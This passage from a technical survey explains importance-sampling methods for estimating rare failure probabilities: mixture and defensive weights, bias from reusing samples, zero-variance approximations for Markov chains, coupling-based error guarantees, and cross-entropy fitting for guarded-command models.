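| Defensive | 13 | 51 | 36 |
| Shared credit | 18 | 1 | 81 |
| Both | 5 | 11 | 84 |

The unusable runs include those that found only one of the two halves. The defensive share alone mostly turned unusable results into harmless but still useless ones. With 20,000 samples per round, both shared-credit versions gave good results every time.

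### Weights that divide by all past proposals

Suppose an engineer has run $T$ rounds, with $n_t$ samples from the proposal $g_t$ in round $t$ and $n$ samples in total. Averaging all the ordinary weights is valid but risky, because one bad early proposal can contribute a few enormous weights. Cornuet, Marin and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling*, instead divide by the mixture of all the proposals, an idea that Eric Veach and Leonidas Guibas had proposed in 1995:

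$$m(x) = \sum_{t=1}^T \frac{n_t}{n}\, g_t(x), \qquad \hat p = \frac1n \sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{i=1}^{n_t} \mathbf 1_A(X_i^t)\,\frac{f(X_i^t)}{m(X_i^t)} .$$

If the proposals are fixed in advance, the estimator is unbiased, because the mixture cancels:

$$E[\hat p] = \sum_{t=1}^T \frac{n_t}{n}\int_A \frac{f(x)}{m(x)}\,g_t(x)\,dx = \int_A \frac{f(x)}{m(x)}\,m(x)\,dx = p .$$

Suppose an engineer estimates $p = P(N \ge 5)$ again, with 1,000 samples from a first proposal centred too far out, at 8, and 1,000 from a second centred at 5. A first-round sample at 5.5 has an ordinary weight of $21p$, because the first proposal rarely produces samples near that point. The second proposal often does, so the mixture weight is only $2p$. Averaging all 2,000 ordinary weights gives a relative error of 34%, compared with 7.5% from the second round alone. With mixture weights, the 2,000 samples also give 7.5%. The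 first round adds almost nothing but does no harm, and the engineer doesn't have to know which round was bad.

Adaptive multiple importance sampling recomputes these weights after every round and fits the next proposal to all the samples so far. Recomputing the weights requires no extra simulator runs, since the engineer can store each run's failure score. But it requires the density of every sample under every proposal, so the number of density evaluations over $T$ rounds grows as $T^2$.

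Cornuet and colleagues compared their method with the same adaptive scheme using ordinary weights, on a curved, banana-shaped target with 5, 10 or 20 inputs. With 200,000 samples per repetition, mixture weights gave a lower mean squared error for every quantity they estimated, and reduced the root mean squared error by a factor of up to 2.5. They ran only ten repetitions, though, and some of the differences could be due to chance. In a population-genetics problem, their method took about 20 minutes to get results similar to those of a two-hour Markov chain run.

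### Bias from reuse

The proof of unbiasedness assumed fixed proposals. In the adaptive algorithm, a sample influences later proposals, which then appear in the denominator of that sample's weight.

A two-run example shows the effect. The first proposal makes a run fail with probability 1/2. The algorithm raises this probability to 0.9 for the second run if the first run fails, and lowers it to 0.1 if the first run passes. After a failing first run, the mixture probability of failure is 0.7, so each failure contributes $p/0.7$ to the sum and the expected estimate is $\frac12(1 + 0.9)\,p/0.7 = 1.36p$. After a passing first run, it is $\frac12(0.1)\,p/0.3 = 0.17p$. The overall expectation is $0.76p$, which is 24% too low, because the algorithm moves towards the failures it has seen and so reduces their weights. With ordinary weights, the expectation is exactly $p$.

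The bias may vanish as the number of samples grows, but this is hard to prove because every weight depends on the entire history. Cornuet and colleagues could prove convergence only when the last round's sample size grows and all the others stay fixed, which does not match how the method is used in practice. They point out that fitting the proposals on a separate set of runs would remove the bias, but those runs would then not be reused.

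Marin, Pudlo and Sedki (2012), in *Consistency of the Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling*, proposed a modification that takes less computation. It fits each new proposal using only the latest round, with ordinary weights, and computes the mixture weights once, at the end. They proved that the estimate converges with probability one as the number of rounds grows, if the sample sizes $n_t$ increase fast enough for $\sum_t 1/n_t$ to be finite. In a population-genetics test with 100 repetitions, the modified version was more accurate than the original, perhaps because errors in the fitted parameters no longer accumulated. That test used $n_t = 100t$, which grows slightly too slowly for the theorem. *Enhanced convergence rates of Adaptive Importance Sampling with recycling schemes* (2025) makes the modified scheme converge faster by replacing the random draws with evenly spread quasi-Monte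 Carlo points.

The theorem's assumptions are poorly suited to rare failures. The theorem requires the weights to have finite variance for every parameter value the fit could produce, which rules out normal proposals with freely fitted variances when the failure set is unbounded. It also uses weights whose normalising constant is known, but here that constant is $p$, the probability being estimated.

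### Defensive mixtures

Since $m(x) \ge (n_t/n)\,g_t(x)$, a mixture weight is never more than $n/n_t$ times the ordinary weight under any one of the proposals. A defensive mixture applies this to the nominal distribution. Keep a fixed share $\alpha$ of it, so that $g = (1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha f$, where $q$ is the fitted part. Then

$$w(x) = \frac{f(x)}{(1-\alpha)\,q(x) + \alpha f(x)} \le \frac1\alpha, \qquad E_g[Z^2] = \int_A f(x)\,w(x)\,dx \le \frac p\alpha .$$

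The second moment of plain Monte Carlo is $p$, so in the worst case a defensive mixture needs about $1/\alpha$ times as many runs as plain Monte Carlo. When the proposal $q$ is good, the mixture raises the second moment by a factor of at most $1/(1-\alpha)$, because $g \ge (1-\alpha)\,q$. For the proposal centred at 5, a 10% defensive share raises the number of samples needed for a 10% error from 570 to about 640.

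This safeguard sacrifices little efficiency, but it doesn't reliably find missing failure regions. In the earlier example with failures above 4 and below $-4.04$, the proposal centred at 4 had a true relative error above one million with 1,000 samples. A 10% defensive share reduces that to about 9. However, only about 100 of the 1,000 samples come from the nominal distribution, and the chance that any of them lands below $-4.04$ is 0.3%. In the other 99.7% of experiments, the engineer still gets an estimate that is 46% too low, with a small error bar. A hit in the missing region is obvious because its weight is about 10, which raises the estimate to 0.01 and widens the error bar. The engineer can expect one such hit after about 375,000 samples, compared with two quadrillion without the defensive share.

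### Safe cross-entropy sampling

A wide distribution can be more useful during the search than in the final estimate. The safe cross-entropy method of Gao and Karniadakis, whose test with three failure regions came up earlier, adds one to the improved cross-entropy method. The proposal is the von Mises–Fisher mixture with Nakagami distances described earlier, except that some distances come from a heavy-tailed inverse Nakagami distribution. The light-tailed share is

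$$\lambda = \tfrac12\big(1 + \cos(\pi\sigma/\sigma_0)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the smooth failure indicator and $\sigma_0$ its starting value. All the distances in the first round therefore come from the heavy-tailed distribution, and almost none in the last. The method starts with 20 mixture components, and a penalty in the fit shrinks the weak ones until it can delete them.

The main tests used 1,000 runs per round, and the search stopped when the coefficient of variation of the weights for the true failure indicator fell below 1.5. The table gives results over 50 repetitions for the rarest setting of each of three problems. "Bias" is the error of the average estimate, and "spread" is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by their mean. The baseline is the improved cross-entropy method with the better of two fixed numbers of components.

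| Problem | Inputs | $p$ | Safe: bias, spread, rounds | Improved: bias, spread, rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four failure regions | 2 | $2.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | 1.5%, 9%, 3.3 | 3.7%, 12%, 7.5 |
| Two opposite regions | 2 | $8.0 \times 10^{-11}$ | under 1%, 6%, 3.9 | 23%, 32%, 6.4 |
| Heat conduction | 10 | $4.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.6%, 3.5%, about 3 | 1.3%, 4.4%, about 3 |

Choosing the number of components badly causes much larger errors than the table shows. The improved method's average was off by 58% with four components, the seemingly natural choice for four regions. On an oscillator with ten inputs, where the engineer has no prior idea where the failure region is, the safe method's spread was 16% and the better fixed version's was 18%.

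None of the tests has more than 20 inputs. Gao and Karniadakis expect the heavy tail to stop helping in high dimension, because nearly all the nominal probability then lies at one distance from the origin. Both distance distributions also use the same distribution of directions, so once its components have settled, the method samples farther from the origin but not in new directions.

### Starting when nothing fails

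If no run in the first round fails, every weight is zero and a population method has nothing to resample or fit. Cornuet and colleagues recommend devoting much of the budget to initialization, using a logistic distribution stretched to make the weights as even as possible. A stretched distribution can produce the first failures when there are only a few inputs, but with hundreds its weights degenerate, as in the earlier example with variance 1.2.

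Initial proposals that produce some failures may still miss a failure region, and Marin and colleagues warn that the algorithm then has almost no chance of finding it later. A population method weights by the true target from the beginning, so it avoids favouring the easiest regions to reach early on, as cross-entropy does. However, this benefits only an engineer who already has failures from every important region.

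Methods for rare failures therefore bring back the intermediate targets. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, use neural networks to reshape the mixture components. During the search, they combine these components with a smooth failure indicator, mixture weights and a broad defensive distribution. Their method can start without any failures and doesn't need simulator gradients, but like the cross-entropy method, it needs a graded failure score.

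All these methods use the same number of simulator runs per round, one for each sample, but they differ in what they keep from each round. Reusing past samples is worthwhile when the runs are slow and the proposals from several rounds are all reasonably good. For example, combining two rounds with proposals centred at 5 would give an error of 5.3%, compared with 7.5% for the last round alone. Reuse helps little when the early rounds aim at much lower levels, because few of those runs fail. The idea of adapting several samplers in parallel was later applied to the paths of a program.

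### How learning errors reach the estimate

All these methods estimate $p$ with a proposal that is itself an estimate. Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann (2026), in *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions*, separate the two errors. An engineer first learns a proposal $\hat g$ from one set of samples and then draws $n$ new ones from it. Let $M = E\int|\hat g(x) - g^*(x)|\,dx$ be the expected total difference between the learned proposal and the zero-variance distribution. Applied to a failure probability, their bound is

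$$E\left|\frac{\hat p}{p} - 1\right| \le \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big(1 + (4nM)^{1/3}\Big)^{3/2} .$$

As $n$ grows, the right-hand side falls only to $2\sqrt M$. Suppose the learned proposal matches $g^*$ except in a region with 5% of the failure probability, where it has almost no mass. Then $M \approx 0.1$, and the estimate stays about 5% too low for any realistic number of final runs. The bound on the average error is 63% here, which is far too pessimistic. The bound is useless for the proposal centred at 5. Half the samples don't fail, so $M$ is at least 1 and the bound never drops below 200%, although 570 samples give a 10% error. Aeckerle-Willems and colleagues nevertheless prove that the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate can't hold uniformly for learned proposals. For every $n$, they construct a target on which a proposal built by smoothing a fixed number of samples has an error that stays above a constant.

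A defensive share $\delta$ restores the $n^{-1/2}$ rate. If $L$ is the root mean integrated squared error of the learned density, the relative variance is at most

$$\frac1n\left(\frac{C_1 L}{\delta} + \frac{C_2\,\delta}{1-\delta}\right),$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the failure set and the defensive density. A larger share protects better against learning errors but wastes more samples. The best $\delta$ is roughly proportional to $\sqrt L$, so if better training makes $L$ sixteen times smaller, the engineer can cut the defensive share to a quarter, and the bound on the variance falls by the same factor. The theorem needs a defensive density with heavy tails, such as a Cauchy distribution. With the nominal distribution in that role, $C_1$ is infinite for an unbounded failure set, and only the cruder bound $p/\alpha$ on the second moment remains.

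An engineer can't measure $M$ or $L$ without knowing $g^*$. If the learning samples all come from one failure region, the fitted density can match them perfectly while both errors remain large.

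## Approximating the zero-variance distribution with a reduced model (from 2008)

Methods that learn a proposal from samples depend on which failures the samples happen to contain. For a Markov chain, the zero-variance distribution has an exact formula in terms of the failure probability from each state, so an engineer can instead approximate those probabilities by calculation before running any simulations. One such method, from 2012, guarantees a correct error bar if the engineer can prove an inequality about a smaller model.

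### The zero-variance transition probabilities

Take a chain that moves from state $x$ to state $y$ with probability $P(x,y)$ and stops when it reaches either failure or a safe state. In this section $h(x)$ is the probability that a run from $x$ ends in failure, not the failure score of earlier sections. It is 1 at failure and 0 at the safe state, and the probability we want is $p = h(x_0)$ for the starting state $x_0$. Everywhere else, averaging over the next step gives

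$$h(x) = \sum_y P(x,y)\,h(y).$$

Conditioning on failure multiplies the probability of each step by the factor by which that step changes the chance of failure:

$$P^*(x,y) = P(x,y)\,\frac{h(y)}{h(x)} .$$

This is the *h-transform*. By the previous equation, the new probabilities from each state sum to 1. A step into the safe state has probability zero, so every run fails. The weight of a run $x_0, \dots, x_n$ is

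$$w = \prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{P(x_i,x_{i+1})}{P^*(x_i,x_{i+1})} = \prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{h(x_i)}{h(x_{i+1})} = \frac{h(x_0)}{h(x_n)} = p,$$

because everything between the first and last states cancels.

Suppose a system starts with one broken component. Each event breaks another with probability 0.3 or repairs one with probability 0.7, and the system fails if ten are broken before all are repaired. The equation for $h$ then has the solution

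$$h(x) = \frac{(7/3)^x - 1}{(7/3)^{10} - 1}, \qquad p = h(1) = 2.8 \times 10^{-4}.$$

| Broken components | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure $h$ | 0.00028 | 0.00093 | 0.0024 | 0.0060 | 0.43 |
| New probability of a breakdown | 1 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

With one broken component, a repair would end the run safely, so under the zero-variance distribution the next event is always a breakdown. Exponential tilting swaps the breakdown and repair probabilities, which makes the breakdown probability 0.7 in every state. This amounts to approximating $h(x)$ by $(3/7)^{10-x}$, which is accurate when many components are broken but isn't zero when none are. So 43% of the tilted runs end safely, and tilting needs 75 runs for a 10% error.

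### Inserting an approximation

Computing $h$ for every state is more work than the original problem, which asks for $h$ only at the start. L'Ecuyer and Tuffin (2008), in *Approximating zero-variance importance sampling in a reliability setting*, therefore replace it with a function $v$ that is easy to compute, and renormalise:

$$q(x,y) = \frac{P(x,y)\,v(y)}{\sum_z P(x,z)\,v(z)} .$$

If $v$ is 1 at failure, a failing run has the weight

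$$w = v(x_0)\prod_{i=0}^{n-1} c(x_i), \qquad c(x) = \frac{\sum_z P(x,z)\,v(z)}{v(x)} .$$

The factor $c(x)$ measures how badly $v$ violates the equation for $h$ at the state $x$. It is 1 everywhere if $v = h$. The factors multiply along the run, so small errors can compound into a large one. The subsolutions used for state-dependent tilting also approximate $h$, but only on the exponential scale.

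L'Ecuyer and Tuffin apply the idea to highly reliable systems, in which components break with probabilities proportional to powers of a small number $\varepsilon$, while repairs are fast. Their simplest $v(x)$ is the probability of the most likely path from $x$ to failure. A shortest-path algorithm finds this path if each step from $x$ to $y$ has length $-\log P(x,y)$.

This works poorly in the example above, where the direct path from one to ten broken components has probability $0.3^9 = 2.0 \times 10^{-5}$, only 7% of $p$. The factor $c$ is 1.21 in every state with two to nine broken components, and long runs are common enough to make the variance infinite. The method works well if the breakdown probability is 0.01. The direct path then accounts for 92% of $p$, $c$ is at most 1.01, and a single run has a relative error of about 0.6%.

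L'Ecuyer and Tuffin prove that using the probability of the most probable path as $v$ gives bounded relative error as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, because $v$ then shrinks at the same rate as $h$ in every state. A detour multiplies the weight by a constant, but it also requires an extra breakdown, and for small $\varepsilon$ the low probability of that breakdown outweighs the constant. The relative error vanishes if $v/h$ tends to 1 in every state, which happens when $v$ adds up the probabilities of all the *dominant paths*, the ones whose probability has the smallest power of $\varepsilon$.

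Their main test has three types of components, and the system fails when fewer than two of any type still work. They set $v$ to the sum of the probabilities of three direct paths, one per type. They compared this with balanced failure biasing, an older method that gives breakdowns a fixed total probability and shares it equally among them. The table converts the variances into the number of runs needed for a 10% error. The corrected version raises $v$ to a power that varies between states, chosen so that $v(x_0)$ matches a rough first estimate of $p$.

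| Components per type | $\varepsilon$ | $p$ | Balanced failure biasing | Direct paths | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 190,000 | 60 | 24 |
| 6 | 0.001 | $1.7 \times 10^{-11}$ | 300,000 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 0.001 | $3.9 \times 10^{-28}$ | failed | 90 | 60 |
| 12 | 0.1 | $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | 22,000,000 | 4,400,000 | 420,000 |

In the third row, a million runs of balanced failure biasing gave an estimate of $1.8 \times 10^{-40}$, twelve orders of magnitude too low. In the last row, failure is rare only because there are many spare components. The direct paths make up about 5% of $p$, and even the corrected approximation is inefficient.

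### Path-ZVA

Listing the dominant paths of a large system by hand is impractical. Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2018), in *Path-ZVA*, find them automatically. The engineer gives each transition an order $r$, meaning that its probability is proportional to $\varepsilon^r$. Repairs usually get order 0 and breakdowns order 1. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. It searches outwards from the starting state and stops once it has covered every state whose order is no higher than that of failure itself.
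2. It removes any cycle that the system can repeat without a low-probability step, and redistributes the probabilities of leaving the cycle.
3. It searches backwards from failure and adds up the dominant paths to get $v$. States just outside the searched region count as failures here, so that the proposal can still reach them.
4. It simulates with the resulting proposal, and returns to the nominal probabilities if a run leaves the searched region.

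Reijsbergen and colleagues prove that the relative error vanishes as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. A simpler version that uses only the order of the shortest path, not its probability, has bounded relative error.

For a fault-tolerant control system with 1.86 trillion states, the search covered only 116 states and their 2,928 neighbours. After eight minutes of searching and two of simulation, the method estimated the fraction of time the system is down as $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$, with a 95% interval of ±0.4%. Two minutes of plain Monte Carlo gave an interval of ±51%.

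Removing cycles matters when repairs are delayed. In one test, a repair crew starts work only when two components of the first type have broken. While only one is broken, a component of the second type can break and be repaired dozens of times. About half of the failure probability comes from runs with such cycles. Balanced failure biasing almost never produces these runs, because it gives each cycle a probability of 1/4, while the nominal probability is about 98%. With 10,000 runs, it estimated $1.14 \times 10^{-7}$ with an interval of ±7%, but the true value is $1.96 \times 10^{-7}$. Path-ZVA's estimate was correct to three digits.

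Simulation is not always the best choice for these models. For a distributed database with about 420,000 states, PRISM, a program that solves Markov chains numerically, usually found the answer within a second. Simulation became necessary when the repair crew handled breakdowns in order of arrival, because the state then had to record that order, which increased the number of states to 2.1 billion.

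Path-ZVA works less well for systems that are reliable because they have many spare components. The search region is then large, and the many slightly less probable paths can together have a higher probability than the dominant ones. The engineer also has to choose the orders, and a poor choice can make the simulation concentrate on a single path and underestimate $p$.

### Guaranteed weights from a smaller chain

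The theorems so far describe the limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, so they don't bound the error for a particular system. Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny (2012), in *Coupling and Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking*, obtain such a bound by computing $v$ from a smaller chain that is more likely to fail than the full one.

The modeller first builds a reduced chain and assigns each state of the full chain to one of its states. Let $\bar h(x)$ be the reduced chain's failure probability from the state assigned to $x$. A numerical solver can compute it because the chain is small. The method requires that, for every state $x$ of the full chain,

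$$\sum_y P(x,y)\,\bar h(y) \le \bar h(x).$$

The proposal is then

$$q(x,y) = P(x,y)\,\frac{\bar h(y)}{\bar h(x)},$$

without renormalisation. By the inequality, these probabilities add up to at most 1, and the proposal uses whatever is left over to end the run in the safe state.

As in the h-transform, the weights cancel along the run, so every failing run has the weight $\bar h(x_0)$ and every other run contributes zero. The average contribution is $p$, so a run fails with probability $p/\bar h(x_0)$, which also shows that $\bar h(x_0)$ is at least $p$. The one-sample relative variance is

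$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}{p^2} = \frac{\bar h(x_0)}{p} - 1,$$

compared with $1/p - 1$ for plain Monte Carlo. If $\bar h(x_0)$ is 1.5 times $p$, 50 runs are enough for a 10% error.

The number of failing runs has a binomial distribution, so the engineer can compute an exact confidence interval. Unlike most of the earlier error bars, this interval stays valid even if the runs miss a failure region. The inequality covers every state, so no failing run can have an unexpectedly large weight.

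### Proving the inequality by coupling

Checking the inequality directly would mean going through every state of the full chain. Barbot and colleagues instead prove it with a *coupling*, which runs two copies of a chain with the same random events and shows that one always stays ahead of the other.

The first example is the pair of queues in series from earlier, which fails if the total number of customers reaches $N$ before the system empties. In the reduced chain, the second queue holds at most $R$ customers, and any others wait in the first queue. A state $(n_1, n_2)$ of the full chain with $n_2 > R$ corresponds to the reduced state $(n_1 + n_2 - R,\, R)$, which has the same total.

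Arrivals and services at the first station have the same effect on the reduced state in both chains. The chains differ only when a customer leaves the second station while $n_2 > R$. With $m = n_1 + n_2 - R$, the full chain moves to a state that corresponds to $(m-1, R)$, while the reduced chain moves to $(m, R-1)$. Both states have the same total number of customers, so the inequality holds if failure is at least as likely from the second state, where one more customer still has to pass through both stations.

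To prove this, start one copy of the reduced chain at $(m, R-1)$ and another at $(m-1, R)$. The first copy always has at least as many customers in total and at least as many in the first queue:

- An arrival adds a customer to both copies.
- A service at the first station leaves the totals unchanged. If the first queues are equally long, the first copy has at least as many customers at the second station, so whenever it can move a customer there, the other copy can too.
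- A service at the second station leaves the first queues unchanged. If the totals are equal, the first copy has no more customers at the second station than the other does, so whenever it loses a customer, the other copy does too.

If the second copy overflows, the first must therefore have overflowed already or do so at the same moment, which proves the inequality.

### Results on queues and random walks

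For overflow at 50 customers, the reduced chain with $R = 4$ gave a confidence interval more than six times narrower than the subsolution method of Dupuis and colleagues, with 20,000 runs each. The table shows larger tests. In the second model, several processes each walk at random between 15 positions and abort at the last one, and failure means that a majority abort. The processes move independently in the reduced chain, so it only has to count how many are at each position. In the third model, the first queue is unbounded and failure means that the second queue reaches $N$ before it empties. The reduced chain treats a first queue of $R$ customers as infinitely long.

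| Model | States in full chain | States in reduced chain | Estimated $p$ | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total in two queues, $N = 1{,}000$ | 1 million | 110,000 | $2.9 \times 10^{-25}$ | ±4% |
| Total in two queues, $N = 5{,}000$ | 25 million | 760,000 | $7.1 \times 10^{-130}$ | ±9% |
| 7 walkers | 170 million | 120,000 | $2.9 \times 10^{-12}$ | ±5% |
| 11 walkers | 8 trillion | 4.5 million | $7.9 \times 10^{-18}$ | ±5% |
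| Second queue, $N = 100$ | infinite | 6,800 | $4.2 \times 10^{-20}$ | ±9% |
| Second queue, $N = 1{,}000$ | infinite | 740,000 | $4.0 \times 10^{-179}$ | ±51% |

PRISM solved the 1,000-customer and seven-walker cases numerically, and its answers agree with the estimates. It ran out of memory with eight walkers and did not finish within 12 hours with 5,000 customers.

The reduced chain doesn't have to be very accurate. For 11 walkers, the interval and the 321,000 runs imply that $\bar h(x_0)$ is about 120 times $p$. Reaching a 10% error would still take only about 12,000 runs, compared with $10^{19}$ for plain Monte Carlo. However, the simulations took almost 19 hours.

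A poor reduction shows up in the results. In the last row, $\bar h(x_0)$ is 82 times the estimate because the rule used to choose $R$ did not work well for long queues, though it had for short ones. Few runs failed, so the interval is wide. For a fourth model, in which the second queue has to fill up before the first, Barbot and colleagues tried a reduced chain that was far more likely to fail than the full one, and they found no better reduction.

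### Infinite chains

In an infinite chain, some runs may never end. For example, a random walk that goes up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4 reaches 0 from $x$ with probability $h(x) = (2/3)^x$. If it starts at 1, this probability is $h(1) = 2/3$, so one simulation in three drifts upwards forever. The h-transform changes the up-probability to $0.6 \times 2/3 = 0.4$. Every run then reaches 0 and has weight 2/3.

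Barbot, Bouyer and Haddad (2024), in *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains*, use this effect for chains whose $h$ is unknown. They prove that plain simulation ends with probability one exactly when the chain is *decisive*, meaning that it almost surely reaches either the target or a state from which the target is unreachable. The proposal built from a reduced chain may be decisive even when the original chain is not.

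The general construction applies to chains whose states have levels, such as the height of a stack. Each step lowers the level by at most one, each level contains finitely many states, and above some level the fraction of level changes that go up exceeds one half by a fixed margin. The reduced chain is a simple walk that also drifts upwards, but less strongly. It is therefore more likely to come back down, which gives the required inequality. Its $\bar h$ has an explicit formula. At low levels, where the inequality may fail, the proposal keeps the nominal probabilities. Every successful run again has the same weight, and the confidence interval is valid.

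The tests of the method used randomised machines with an unbounded stack. One machine empties its stack with probability 0.32 and is decisive, so plain simulation also works but takes longer. Another empties its stack with probability 0.52 and is not decisive, so plain simulation might never end. Neither probability is small, so these tests don't show how the method performs on rare failures.

### Finding a reduced model

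The modeller has to supply the reduced chain, the map from full states to reduced ones and the coupling proof. Software does the rest, but each simulation step requires evaluating $\bar h$ at every possible next state. This is easy when only three events can happen next, but a program that draws a continuous random number has infinitely many possible next states.

The reductions that worked all change the system in ways that can only make failure more likely, such as keeping customers in the system longer. The proofs rely on an ordering of the states in which more customers are always worse. Many programs have no obvious ordering like this. In a driving simulator, braking harder can prevent a collision with the car in front but cause one with the car behind, so making the brakes either stronger or weaker could make a crash less likely from some states.

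The inequality must also hold in states that lead to failure in ways nobody has thought of. Setting $\bar h$ to 1 everywhere except in the safe state always satisfies it, but this leaves the nominal probabilities unchanged and gives plain Monte Carlo. To do better, the modeller has to prove that some states are unlikely to lead to failure, which is hard for an unfamiliar program.

An engineer can still use an unproven $\bar h$ and renormalise wherever the inequality fails. Barbot and colleagues show that the weight of a failing run is then at least $\bar h(x_0)$ but may be unbounded, so the guarantees no longer hold. The simulation can check the inequality in the states it visits, but if $\bar h$ is much too low in some region, the proposal rarely goes there and the check will probably miss the error. Using cross-entropy to fit one parameter per command of the model needs no reduced chain,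 but it doesn't provide these guarantees either. Barbot, Bouyer and Haddad leave the automatic construction of reduced chains to future work.

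## Cross-entropy for Markov models written as guarded commands (from 2012)

A model without a known reduced chain still has a source text, which is often short even when the Markov chain it describes has trillions of states. In 2012 Cyrille Jégourel, Axel Legay and Sean Sedwards defined a proposal with one parameter for each command in this text, and fitted the parameters by cross-entropy.

This work belongs to *statistical model checking*. The engineer writes a formal model of the system and expresses the event of interest as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for claims about the order of events, such as "some component stays broken until the whole system fails". Software simulates the model many times, checks whether each trace (the record of one run) satisfies the formula, and estimates the probability as the fraction of traces that do. An exhaustive model checker such as PRISM instead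 computes the probability from all the states. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) explains that rare events are difficult for simulation but not for exhaustive methods, and that the reverse is true of large numbers of states.

### A model with two commands

A guarded command combines a condition on the current state (the guard), a positive rate that may depend on the state, and an action that changes the state. *Rare Events for Statistical Model Checking* (Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez, 2016) describes the simulation as a race in which every command whose guard holds draws an exponentially distributed waiting time with its own rate, and the command with the shortest time carries out its action.

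Suppose each of three machines breaks down about once in 100 hours of operation, and one mechanic needs an hour on average for a repair. If $b$ is the number of broken machines, two commands describe the whole system:

| Command | Guard | Rate per hour | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | $b < 3$ | $0.01\,(3-b)$ | $b \leftarrow b+1$ |
| Repair | $b > 0$ | $1$ | $b \leftarrow b-1$ |

One machine is broken at the start, and the system fails if all three are broken before all three work again. The probability of failure is $p = 1/5051$, or about $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$, so plain Monte Carlo needs about 505,000 runs for a 10% error.

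### One multiplier per command

Ad Ridder had already applied cross-entropy to such systems in 2005, with a separate parameter for every transition of the Markov chain. One of Ridder's test models has 40,320 states and about 400,000 transitions, but only 12 commands. Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards (2012), in *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking*, therefore give each command $k$ a single positive multiplier $\lambda_k$. Let $r_k(x)$ be the command's rate in state $x$, or zero if its guard doesn't hold. The proposal then picks command $k$ with probability

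$$\frac{\lambda_k\, r_k(x)}{\sum_j \lambda_j\, r_j(x)} .$$

Setting every multiplier to 1 gives the nominal distribution. If a trace visits the states $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and executes command $k_s$ in state $x_s$, its weight is

$$w = \prod_s \frac{1}{\lambda_{k_s}}\cdot\frac{\sum_j \lambda_j\, r_j(x_s)}{\sum_j r_j(x_s)} .$$

The simulator can update this product after each step, so it never has to list the states.

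The cross-entropy method chooses the multipliers that maximise the weighted log-likelihood of the failing traces,

$$F(\lambda) = \sum_{i\ \text{failing}} w_i \sum_s \Big[\log\lambda_{k_s} - \log\sum_j \lambda_j\, r_j(x_s)\Big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero doesn't give an explicit solution, because every multiplier appears in the second logarithm. Jégourel and colleagues put the current multipliers into that part and solve for the new ones. With $U_k$ for the number of times a trace executes command $k$, the update is

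$$\lambda_k^{\text{new}} = \lambda_k \cdot \frac{\sum_i w_i\, U_k(i)}{\sum_i w_i \sum_s \lambda_k r_k(x_s)\big/\sum_j \lambda_j r_j(x_s)} .$$

The numerator is the number of times the command ran in the failing traces. The denominator is the expected number of times the current proposal would pick it in the same states. A command that runs in failing traces more often than expected gets a larger multiplier.

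In the three-machine model, failing traces contain 2.02 breakdowns and 0.02 repairs on average. Under the nominal model, the expected counts in the same states are 0.03 breakdowns and 2.01 repairs. With unlimited runs, the first update therefore multiplies the breakdown rate by 67 and the repair rate by about 0.01, which increases the ratio of breakdown rate to repair rate by a factor of 6,800. The second update raises this factor to 7,640, which is nearly optimal. A single run then has a relative error of 10%.

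### A unique optimum, but no proof of convergence

Multiplying every $\lambda_k$ by the same constant leaves the proposal unchanged, so the optimum can be unique only up to scale. Jégourel and colleagues prove that any solution is a maximum by writing the second derivative of $F$ in a direction $y$ as minus a weighted sum of the squares

$$\left(\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_k}}\;y_k - \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_j}}\;y_j\right)^2 .$$

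A square is zero only if $y$ changes both multipliers by the same factor. Uniqueness also follows from writing $F$ as a function of the logarithms of the multipliers. $F$ is then a linear function minus logarithms of sums of exponentials. Each of these logarithms is convex, so $F$ is concave and has no separate local maxima where the search could get stuck. If two groups of commands never compete in the same state, their relative scale is undetermined, but it doesn't affect the proposal.

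The 2012 paper asserts that if the update converges, it converges to the optimum, but does not prove that it converges. Legay and colleagues later wrote that it does, again without a proof. A partial result follows from the inequality $\log u \le u - 1$. Applying it to the ratio of new to old total rates gives a lower bound on $F$ that equals $F$ at the old multipliers, and the update maximises this bound. An update therefore never lowers $F$ on a fixed set of traces. But the algorithm draws new traces in each round, and a small or unrepresentative batch can move the multipliers in the wrong direction.

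### Repair and chemical models

The first test was Ridder's 40,320-state model. It has six groups of three to seven components, with one breakdown command and one repair command per group. Failure means that all components in at least one group are broken before the system returns to full working order. The rates imply a probability between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. Each round used 10,000 traces. The average estimate over about 20 rounds, excluding the first two, was 1.7% below PRISM's exact answer. The variance was more than $10^5$ times smaller than plain Monte Carlo's.

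The multipliers for four of the six repair commands shrank towards zero during the fit, so the proposal stopped producing failures that include those repairs. This may explain some of the 1.7% shortfall. The rates imply that more than 99% of the failure probability comes from the group with only three components, so the test provides little evidence about systems with several important ways to fail.

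In the second model, molecules of types A and B combine into C, which decays into D and then E. The model starts with 1,000 molecules each of A and B and needs just three commands. Only about 170 million combinations of the five counts can occur, because each reaction converts molecules into the next type. Jégourel and colleagues put the state space at about $10^{15}$, a figure that treats the counts as independent, but even the smaller number exceeds their limit of roughly $10^8$ states for exhaustive methods.

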